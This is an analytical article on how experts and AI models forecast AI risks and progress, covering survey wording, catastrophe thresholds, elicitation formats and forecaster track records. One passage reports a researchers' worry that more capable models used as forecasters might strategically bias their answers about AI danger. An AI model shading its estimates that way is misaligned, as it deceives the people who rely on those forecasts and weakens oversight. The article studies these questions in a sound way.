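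The rounds ran online from September to November 2025. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did so once assuming that nobody adopts new safeguards and again assuming pragmatic, cost-effective ones. The feedback between rounds included the experts' written comments and an AI-written summary of them. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

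Without new safeguards, the experts' mean estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. With safeguards, that estimate fell to 12%, but none of the 24 fell below 5%. The comparison is rough because the questionnaire described the safeguards in one sentence, so experts may have imagined quite different policies.

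The panel agreed less about priorities. When panelists each chose their three top concerns from the full list, only 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice. They agreed more about who is most exposed to harm (AI users and the public) and who is most responsible for preventing it (governments and the developers of general-purpose AI).

Saeri and colleagues argue that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. Whether their argument applies here depends on what the experts were rating.

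### Two meanings of "catastrophic"

LEAP's Wave 9 also included a question about a much smaller "major harm event", which helps show how much the threshold matters. In the last two columns of the table, an event or harm needs to meet only one of the thresholds.

| | LEAP catastrophe | LEAP major harm event | MIT catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | More than 10% of humanity | At least 50 | More than 1 million |
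| Money | Not counted | $100 billion in damage | $100 billion or more in losses |
| Other harms | Not counted | Not counted | Examples: global democratic collapse, a total surveillance state |
| What one answer covers | All AI-caused catastrophes | All AI-driven events | One of 24 risks |
| Figure reported | Median | Median | Mean |
| Experts' estimate | 0.3% by 2030 | Roughly 15% by 2031 | 10% or more by 2030 for 18 risks |

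The 15% is the approximate product of two median estimates from the experts: a 62% chance of a major harm event by 2050 and a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2031. Multiplying medians gives only an approximation, but lowering the threshold raised the LEAP experts' estimate about fiftyfold. That is more than the ratio between the 10% that the MIT experts gave to many risks and LEAP's 0.3%.

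The MIT threshold of a million deaths is 800 times lower than LEAP's, which is a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. The MIT financial threshold of $100 billion is lower still. In its separate project on AI-made forecasts, the Forecasting Research Institute treats $220 billion of damage as equivalent to 100,000 deaths, and at that rate $100 billion corresponds to about 45,000 deaths. The MIT scale also labels losses from $100 billion upwards as "economic collapse", although $100 billion is less than 0.1% of the world's annual output. Experts who went by the label would therefore have been rating a very different event from those who went by the number.

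The MIT losses could also build up over five years, whereas LEAP asked about a single event. Under slow AI progress, LEAP's median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $25 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031. If losses grow steadily between those years, they will total about $170 billion from 2026 to 2030. Cybercrime losses in one country could therefore pass the MIT threshold if AI were responsible for three-fifths of them.

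Definitions probably don't explain the whole difference between these forecasts. LEAP's 15% covers every kind of AI-driven event that kills 50 people, while the MIT experts gave 10% or more to each of 18 separate risks. If those risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because the risks are probably linked, but even if they overlapped as much as possible, the chance would be about 21.5%, the figure for the most likely single risk.

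The MIT panelists were risk specialists judging their own areas, and Saeri and colleagues accept that such people may be unusually worried. The MIT figures are also means, which a few high answers can raise. The answer format may have raised them further, since people who must divide 100 points among five boxes may put a few in each. That would help explain why the panel still gave even unequal performance across social groups a 5% chance of catastrophe after safeguards. Only asking both panels the same question would show how much each of these differences matters.

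MIT's public summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, puts the finding about the 18 risks at the top and defines "catastrophic" further down. Readers who stop at the headline could easily mistake the finding for a forecast of mass death.

### Experts inside risk models

Some researchers split a catastrophe into steps and ask experts about each one, instead of asking for its overall probability. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work, drawing on a workshop of 22 specialists. One approach estimates the yearly damage that AI-assisted cyberattacks cause from the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage a successful attack does. Suppose 100 attackers each try 10 times a year, 5% of attempts succeed and each success does $1 million of damage. The yearly damage is $50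 million. If experts think AI would double both the attempts and the success rate, the estimate rises to $200 million.

Modellers need experts to estimate how often criminals would succeed with an AI, because benchmarks only measure what the AI can do. Splitting the problem into several inputs makes each question easier, but the errors multiply. If a panel overestimates each of four inputs by 50%, the final estimate will be about five times too high. Modellers also usually assume that the inputs are unrelated, although an AI that is good at writing malware is probably good at hiding it too. Ten inputs form 45 pairs that might be linked, and asking experts about all of them would take a lot of work.

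The workshop participants thought that useful estimates require knowledge of both a field such as cyberattack and what current AI can do, but few people have both. They considered superforecasters as partial substitutes, but it is unclear whether a generalist can judge how much an AI system helps with one step of an attack. Using AI models in place of experts is cheaper, but AI would then be estimating the dangers of AI. Jackson and colleagues worry that more capable models might bias their answers strategically.

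Modellers can't test these models against the disasters they describe without waiting for one to happen, but they can vary an uncertain input and see whether the conclusion changes. If it barely changes, an error in that input matters less, though the model may still leave out the most important route to disaster. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it.

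### AI models as panellists

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) replaced the whole expert panel with language models. They gave a model five personas, including a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer, and had each one make an estimate and explain it. The personas then revised their estimates in a Delphi process facilitated by a language model.

The real target quantities can't be observed, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panels on known benchmark scores. They hid one AI agent's score on a hacking benchmark and asked a panel to estimate it from the other agents' scores. Across three benchmarks, panels run on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were typically off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, while guessing the other agents' average score gave errors of 12 to 20 points. On two of the benchmarks, the estimates became useless when the researchers removed the names of the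 agents and the benchmark, so the panels were using prior information about each agent. The panels' uncertainty ranges did less well, containing the true score 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

The researchers then repeated three studies of human experts. In one, two human panels had estimated how likely an attacker was to build working malware with help from AI systems of varying ability, and their estimates differed by 16.6 points on average. The GPT-5.1 panel's estimates were within 5 points of one human panel's. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because the other human panel gave lower estimates and nobody knows which was right.

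When panelists misread a question, as some human experts did in the ice-sheet study, an AI panel is much easier to reconvene than a human one. In a study of ransomware, the AI panels' estimates of the typical ransom were much lower than the human experts'. The personas' written reasoning showed that most had multiplied the average payment of $550,000 by the 30% chance that a victim pays, although the question concerned only victims who do pay. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question and reran the panel, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median.

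In the third study, the ice-sheet elicitation, both AI panels had a median of about 65 mm of sea-level rise for 2050 under high warming, roughly half the human median of 120 mm. For 2300, the two AI panels differed by a factor of 2.6.

A panel of five personas on one model is closer to one expert than to five, because the personas give similar estimates. In the ransomware study, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points before discussion and 0.5 afterwards, while the same persona on two different models differed by 4.8 points before and 4.4 afterwards.

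The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) takes the median forecast of four different AI models, which search the web, choose their sources and submit new forecasts every week. At its launch in September 2026, AIRO put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity at 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. LEAP's experts had given 0.3%, 2% and 5%.

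AIRO's figures are only partly an independent check on LEAP's, because models that search the web can find LEAP's published forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute lists the four models as GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. All four come from OpenAI or Anthropic, companies whose products may cause the risk being forecast. The models' forecasts for 2050 still ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

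### AI forecasters against people

Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. In a Metaculus tournament in the second quarter of 2025, a team of professional forecasters beat the best bots by 20 points a question. The spring 2026 tournament covered 297 questions, according to Metaculus (2026), and the professionals' lead was 1.25 points, small enough to be due to chance.

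The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that in July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. A system from the company Cassi AI ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets. The superforecasters had last made forecasts in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for differences between the questions.

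In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a firm that sells human forecasts, disputes what this result means. It points out that one of the market questions asked whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which is largely a matter of looking up climate data. It adds that nobody has tested whether the leading systems forecast independently or mostly repackage market prices. The firm has a commercial reason to object, but copying market prices would matter for long-run questions about AI, which often have no good market to copy.

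### Why short-run success may not carry over

The tournaments reward skills that are less useful for long-run questions. For a question that resolves within a few months, a model can usually find recent data, the frequency of similar events and often a market price quickly. None of these exist for a question about catastrophe in 2050. Lorenz and Fritz found that AI panels stayed close to human panels on questions near known baselines, but diverged from them and from each other as the questions moved further from those baselines.

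Many questions about AI's impacts are also conditional, such as how much the risk would rise if progress were rapid. About a year before Alexander's article, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI models on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The researchers Alexander spoke to thought the models had improved but were still behind the best superforecasters. This weakness affects AIRO, which asks models how the risk would change if AI capabilities advanced faster than expected.

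Both human and AI forecasters also have trouble predicting AI progress. As an example of forecasters underestimating it, Alexander cites the 5% chance they gave in the summer of 2026 to AI solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. Forecasters who do well on other subjects have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, so general forecasting skill doesn't guarantee accuracy on this one. If the models behind AIRO also underestimate it, their estimates for 2050 may assume AI systems that are too weak.

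Researchers can test some long-run forecasting skills without waiting decades. The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations over thousands of years. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play the game out many times to measure the probability of each outcome and the effect of the decision.

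## What happens when the question is poorly defined?

LEAP and MIT reported very different chances of an AI catastrophe largely because the two panels were judging different events. Decision analysts check for this problem with the clairvoyant test. A question passes if a clairvoyant who can see the whole future, but can't read the questioner's mind, could answer it without asking what it means. "Will the official US unemployment rate for December 2030, as first published, be above 8%?" passes. "Will AI have transformed the economy by 2040?" fails, because the clairvoyant could know every wage and growth figure for 2040 and still not know whether the questioner would call the result a transformation.

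When a question is poorly defined, each expert has to choose a meaning. The organisers then can't tell whether two answers differ because the experts expect different things or because they read the question differently, and they can't score either answer once the outcome is known.

### Every task or every occupation

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Its October 2023 survey received 2,778 replies. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes two questions about when AI will surpass people at everything. Each question went to a separate, randomly chosen group.

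In the tasks question, 1,714 people forecast when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". In the occupations question, 774 people forecast when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that for any occupation "machines could be built to carry out the task better and ..." than people. Both groups were asked to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore anything where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

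An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The forecast date for machines being able to do every occupation should therefore be the same as the date for every task, or earlier. In all three surveys, the date for occupations was more than 60 years later.

| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
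| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the answers to the two questions differ. If the questions describe the same event, the gap is a framing effect, a change in answers caused by wording or format. But the two groups' questionnaires differed in several ways, any of which could have contributed.

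Only the tasks group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. That could explain much of the gap only if the occupations group expected a disaster that would set AI back by decades, and probably few of them did.

The questions asked just before may better explain the difference. The occupations group first forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. The tasks group considered four items from a list of 39 that included folding laundry and playing Angry Birds. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone who has just thought about folding laundry.

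In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add two possibilities that their question testing suggested. Respondents may have counted physical work as part of an occupation but not as part of a task. They may also have forecast when firms would adopt the machines, despite the instruction not to. Or the word "task" may suggest something narrow with a clear end, whereas most jobs include unwritten responsibilities.

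The organisers could separate these explanations with an experiment, for example by giving one random group the occupations question without the four jobs and seeing how much of the gap disappeared. Even then, neither question would pass the clairvoyant test. Suppose that in 2060 machines do everything better and more cheaply than people except comfort dying patients, who prefer a person. The clairvoyant would have to ask whether comforting them counts as a task at which machines still fail or as one of the human advantages that respondents should ignore.

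Readers also lose track of the definitions. Sarma and colleagues discuss the 69-year gap, but they describe the tasks question as being about machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That wording comes from a survey that Müller and Bostrom ran about ten years earlier, and it describes a much lower standard.

### Years, probabilities and curves

The organisers also varied the format of the answers. Half the respondents said how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the milestone. The other half gave the probability that it would happen within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. On the tasks question, those who gave years put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away.

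This difference can't come from a vague definition, because both halves read the same definition. It suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast and worked one out from the numbers they were shown. Grace and colleagues found the same pattern in 2016 and 2022. They don't know which format is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight.

To get a headline result, analysts fit a smooth curve to each respondent's three answers, which gives the chance of the milestone by any year, and then average the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers to see how much each choice mattered.

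| Choice | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| Tasks or occupations | 2047 or 2116 |
| Giving years or giving probabilities (tasks question) | 2040 or 2057 |
| Both questions pooled with equal weight | 2073 |
| Original curve, or one that fits all three answers exactly | Almost no change |
| Mean or median of the curves | Little change, but the median gives a narrower spread |

The original curve was a gamma distribution, which has only two adjustable parameters and so usually can't pass through three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. Most fits were acceptable, though, and replacing the curves hardly changed the average.

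The choice between mean and median mainly affects the early years, when the median gives AI a lower chance of having arrived, and the late years, when it gives a higher one. For full automation by 2080 or 2100, the answers cluster near 0% and near 100%, so very few respondents gave an answer near the average of about 50%. The geometric mean of odds doesn't help, because so many people answered exactly 0% or 100%.

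Dates far in the future depend more on the fitted curve than on the experts' answers. With the original method, the occupations forecast reaches an 80% chance in 2843. The respondents who gave probabilities had considered dates no more than 50 years ahead, and their typical answer for full automation by then was 10%. A fitted curve must also approach 100% eventually, even for a respondent who thinks full automation will never happen. Adamczewski's rerun of the original method gave 2110 for occupations, while the paper has 2116. The difference is small, but it is a reason not to quote such dates to the year.

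Adamczewski recommends pooling the tasks and occupations questions because readers otherwise pick one. Of 20 articles citing the survey, seven gave a date for human-level AI. Six gave only the tasks date, one gave both, and none gave only the later occupations date. The objection to pooling is that the pooled date, 2073, answers a question nobody was asked. Pooling makes sense if both groups had the same event in mind, but not if "every task" made people think of desk work and "every occupation" made them think of plumbers as well. Adamczewski is only moderately confident that pooling is an improvement, and would rather report a range, from a 20% chance by 2048 to an 80% chance by 2103. Even that range hides a lot of disagreement, since the middle half of respondents gave anything from 1% to 60% for 2048.

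Respondents to the survey also said how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they began working in it. Extending that pace forward gives a median of 19 years, much closer to the 24 years from the tasks question than to the 93 years from the occupations question. This supports the earlier date only modestly, because an area such as image recognition can reach human level long before machines can do every job.

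All of these dates reflect opinion in 2023. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and published the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. Judging by the subtitle, researchers' expected dates seem to have moved earlier again.

### Five per cent or one in 15 million

The answer format can matter far more when the probability is small. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey in which people estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. Those who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%. Others saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, which is lower by a factor of 750,000.

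Researchers in the AI Impacts surveys also gave a median of 5% for an outcome like extinction, so critics wonder whether they meant something far smaller. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods argues that they probably didn't, because someone whose real estimate was one in a million would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%, and many respondents gave 10% or more. People who had thought a lot about the effects of advanced AI gave similar or slightly higher figures than people who hadn't. AI Impacts also knows of only one study that found such a large effect. The lightning example may also have pulled people towards tiny numbers, just as percentages may pull them towards whole numbers.

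A more basic problem is what the 5% refers to. AI Impacts asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and it accepts that nobody knows how much of the probability is for literal extinction. Some respondents mentioned other disasters in their comments. A newspaper that reports a 5% risk of extinction therefore leaves out the disempowerment part of the question.

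In 2023, AI Impacts randomly assigned researchers one of three versions of a question about the probability that AI advances cause human extinction or disempowerment. The first covered any such outcome, the second only cases in which people lose control of AI, and the third only the next 100 years. The medians were 5%, 10% and 5%, and AI Impacts regards their similarity as evidence that the finding is robust. They are good evidence that researchers do not typically think the risk is negligible. But loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so the second version should not have a higher probability than the first. Respondents may have been reacting to the general subject more than to the exact words.

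When two polls differ in several ways, comparing them can't show how much each change affected the answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a poll of an audience at Harvard, using a question adapted from the basic version. The average answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers. But the organisers had added a remark about "unimpeded" AI development, replaced free answers with ranges such as 40–60%, and polled people who had chosen to attend, more than two years after the survey.

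### What did LEAP's 23% mean?

LEAP's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. Panellists forecast "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The Forecasting Research Institute at first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and outperforms any software engineer, although the panellists had not given a probability.

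Intersubjective resolution means settling a question by what a panel later says. It lets organisers score forecasts of things that nobody can measure objectively. But the share of the panel expected to choose a scenario equals the scenario's probability only if the panel will be unanimous and right.

One critic worked through an example. An expert believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. They expect 49 of 57 panellists to choose the rapid scenario if progress is rapid, and 13 to choose it if progress is slower. The share they should expect is

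(0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13) / 57 = 37%

The critic rounded this to 35%. Either way, an expert who answers the question correctly gives a figure well above their own probability.

Under LEAP's squared-error scoring, the expert's best answer is 37%. If LEAP scored by absolute error, the same expert's best answer would be the likelier result, 13 panellists, or 23% of the panel.

Readers cannot work out from the published average of 23% how likely the experts thought rapid progress was without knowing how accurate the experts expected one another to be. If they all shared the imaginary expert's view of the panel, the average would imply that they gave rapid progress almost no chance. If they expected a tenth of the panel to choose wrongly whether or not progress was rapid, it would imply a 16% chance. If they expected 60% of the panel to recognise rapid progress and 5% to see it where there was none,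 it would imply a 33% chance.

Many panellists may also have misread the question and given their own probability. The scenario descriptions filled three and a half pages and did not restate the question at the end. One superforecaster on the panel later admitted to misreading it, and even the institute's report described the question in more than one way.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, an online post from November 2025, compares the panel's question about AI progress to asking what share of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain Icelandic volcano has erupted since today. The share will be close to 0% or 100%, and the post's author could not see how to get a probability from such answers. Squared-error scoring provides a way, because an expert who gives the eruption a 51% chance would get the best expected score by answering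 51%. This works because volcanologists will agree about whether the volcano erupted, but panellists may not agree about which of three descriptions matches several years of AI progress.

The researchers defended the design. They argued that people in 2030 may dispute which scenario came true, so organisers who collected only personal beliefs could never tell which experts had been accurate. Forecasting the panel's judgment, they said, also separates the state of AI from the opinions of one stubborn member who would choose "rapid" whatever happened. They added that this was one of 18 questions, and that each of the report's main findings had several kinds of support. The critics' best reply is that the same answer can reflect two very different beliefs. An expert who answers 50% may think that rapid progress has an even chance of happening and that the panel will recognise it if it does,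 or may think that the panel will choose at random.

The institute accepted that the wording was wrong, and by early December 2025 it had changed the report and the announcement to say that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panellists will choose the rapid scenario. Quoting the original sentence as a 23% chance of that scenario is a mistake.

### The lowest scenario

The same post also objected that the slow scenario was too fast. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, write songs as good as a major label's, and resolve most customer complaints. Household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Panellists who expected less progress had no lower option, and the post expressed concern that the range of choices would raise everyone's expectations.

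One of the report's authors replied that panellists had to choose the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower. Some panellists had complained of the opposite problem, that AI had already reached the slow scenario in 2025. But the author agreed that the published results should mention the "best match" condition.

The reply answers the point about logic but not the one about anchoring, and only a test with different scenarios could show how large the anchoring effect was. Progress in 2026 has made the slow scenario look less ambitious, at least for research, because AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems in that scenario but now solves famous open problems in mathematics. Household robots are harder to judge. The post reports that in December 2025, forecasters on Metaculus did not expect a reliable general-purpose one until mid-2032.

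By 2030, AI could exceed the rapid scenario in mathematics but fall short of the slow one in kitchen work. Even a clairvoyant would have to ask which counts for more before choosing a scenario, and the instructions left each panellist to decide.

### Remedies and their costs

Pilot interviews are the easiest remedy. AI Impacts has test respondents take the survey while saying aloud what they think each question means. An hour of this would probably have exposed LEAP's confusion between a share and a probability. Interviews don't catch every problem, though. When the 2023 respondents estimated how much slower AI progress would have been with half the funding or computing power, a surprising number answered 0% or 100%, which Grace and colleagues took as a possible sign of misunderstanding. Fixing a flawed question also makes it harder to measure changes of opinion. AI Impacts keeps its wording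 almost identical from one survey to the next for this reason, and answers to a clearer occupations question would no longer be comparable with those from 2016.

Wording a question several ways in the same survey shows how much the answers depend on the wording. If AI Impacts had used only the tasks question, no one would have seen the 69-year gap, and readers would have taken 2047 for a firmer date than it was. But each wording needs its own respondents, which is practical with 2,778 people and much less so with a panel of 15 specialists. Comparing wordings also doesn't show which answer to believe, and most people who cite the results will choose one anyway.

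Concrete scenarios give everyone the same picture, so economists can use them to forecast growth under a stated level of AI capability. However, each scenario combines many developments that may not happen together. Adding scenarios, such as one in which AI hardly improves after 2025, would cover more possible futures, but panellists would have more to read and compare, and tired respondents give worse answers.

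Intersubjective resolution works better when the organisers define a yes-or-no event. In its 2026 question about artificial general intelligence, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when most of the panel would agree that it existed. Experts can put a probability on that event, which avoids confusing shares with probabilities. The answer still combines a forecast about AI with a forecast about the panel, and panellists may change their idea of general intelligence as they get used to more capable systems.

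Organisers can also ask for the belief and the scoreable forecast separately. LEAP could have asked each panellist for the chance of each scenario, and then for the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if progress was rapid, and if it was not. These answers could be used to check the panellist's forecast of the overall share. Someone who gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it does not, should forecast an overall share of 36%. If they forecast 23% instead, they have probably misread one of the questions. This approach adds several questions to a long survey, and nobody can score the personal belief, so panellists have less reason to think hard about it.

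Measurable proxies come closest to passing the clairvoyant test. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI would succeed 80% of the time on METR's software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median date was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. The clairvoyant could answer by looking up METR's results, as long as METR was still publishing them and had not changed its method. Such details matter even for questions that look precise. For example, a forecast that AI will solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2026 could be right if a proof is enough but wrong if the official prize is required, since the prize can take years to be awarded.

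Experts can also disagree widely about a precisely defined question. Sarma and colleagues report that in 2025 a quarter of LEAP's experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. These experts mostly agreed on what the question meant.

The main drawback of a proxy is that it can miss what the decision-maker wants to know. A finance ministry cares about jobs, which METR's software tasks don't measure. An AI could pass the eight-hour mark on those tasks while firms went on hiring programmers as before, or it could stay below the mark and still replace most call-centre staff. Organisers can ask about the link directly, for example by asking what US unemployment will be two years after an AI passes the mark. Both parts of that question are measurable, but organisers can score the answers only if an AI passes the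 mark, and even then they can't tell whether AI caused the change in unemployment.

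## Can AI experts be weighted by their track record?

Questions with measurable answers, such as how long a software task AI can complete by a given date, could serve as seed questions. A panel's forecast of economic growth in 2050 would then give more weight to people who had been right about AI so far. The seed questions would have to resolve within a year or two and be numerous enough to separate skill from luck. People who do well on them would also have to be better than others at forecasting long-run impacts, which nobody can check yet. Sarma and colleagues propose regular tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, with accuracy records for machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. They call extending this to long horizons an open problem.

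### The 2022 tournament

One of the longest records comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists answered 172 questions in 2022 about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, published in September 2025, scores the 38 questions that had resolved. The table shows the probability each group gave to results that AI later achieved. Domain experts are specialists in the question's subject.

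| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the domain experts gave each of the four results a probability 2.2 to 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives odds of 65 to 1 in the experts' favour if the results are independent, but all four came from the same rapid improvement in language models. Treated as a single piece of evidence, they give odds closer to 3 to 1.

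The domain experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air was 0.60 million tonnes a year and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. In both cases, the experts expected faster progress in their own field than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Their better record on AI may therefore owe more to general optimism about technology than to better judgment.

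Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. A comparison group of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring at about the tournament's 3rd percentile. But individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. A good score therefore partly reflects a habit of predicting that little will happen, which made forecasts less accurate on the AI questions.

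Combining forecasts improved accuracy far more than choosing between the groups would have. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast.

The institute also compared each participant's short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-run risks, and found correlations close to zero. This suggests that accurate and inaccurate participants held similar views about long-run risk, so moderate weighting by accuracy would have changed the group's estimates very little. If one or two people had received most of the weight, as often happens in the classical model, the result would have depended on who they were. Short-run skill could still be useful for long-run forecasts, but this can't be tested yet because the forecasts run to 2100.

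The choice of questions may be part of the problem. Experts and superforecasters disagreed strongly about the risks of extinction but gave similar answers to many of the short-run questions, so the outcomes of those questions could not show which group was more accurate. Some questions that resolve in 2030 should be more useful. For example, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists, and the domain experts gave 9%.

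### A survey of 421 forecasters

Around the start of 2025, the newsletter AI Digest surveyed 421 people on what AI would be like at the end of that year. Most of them came through social media and the newsletter itself. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that half of the participants expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, much sooner than the typical researcher in the AI Impacts surveys did.

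| Question | Value when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
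| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted the benchmark results well but underestimated revenue by half and overestimated public concern. Some also gave ranges meant to have an 80% chance of containing the result. The ranges contained the result 70% to 87% of the time on the five benchmarks and 58% of the time for revenue.

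Although these results seem to favour people who expect fast progress, forecasters within the group who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored slightly worse on the benchmark questions than those who expected them later, a difference well within chance (p = 0.39). Someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think they are a poor measure of progress towards human-level AI. Epoch AI cites Ege Erdil, co-founder of the company Mechanize, as someone who has argued for timelines of several decades for that reason.

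The scores also depended partly on luck, since two equally skilled people could have earned quite different scores by answering a week apart. In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. Forecasts made before the announcement had a median about 30% below the final result, and later ones had a median about 10% above it.

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who came third, answered a week before the announcement. In a review on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra reports being somewhat too optimistic about most of the benchmarks and forecasting far too little revenue, at $17 billion. Cotra then listed five things that AI would probably still be unable to do at the end of 2026. One was writing, from scratch, a paper good enough for a leading journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. AI met that standard during 2026. Cotra expected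 about one in five of these predictions to fail, so one miss does not indicate poor calibration, but Cotra scored well in 2025 and still missed one of the biggest developments of 2026.

### LEAP and the mathematics surprise

LEAP's forecasts were generally lower, and AI overtook many of them within months. Todd, a panellist, forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, only 23% of the experts and 6% of the public had expected AI to master the benchmark by the end of 2030.

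Todd found the same pattern on other questions. Todd's forecast that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026 was well above the average forecast, but AI reached 53% a year early. By spring, AI's performance on METR's software tasks had reached the level most panellists forecast for the end of 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had $100 billion by July.

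Forecasters' largest miss was on the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. In September 2026 an OpenAI system seems to have solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, although formal validation could take several years. The median AI researcher in the December 2024 survey had expected such a result in about 2054. A year before the apparent solution, LEAP's experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a prize problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Todd's estimate was 7% by the end of 2027.

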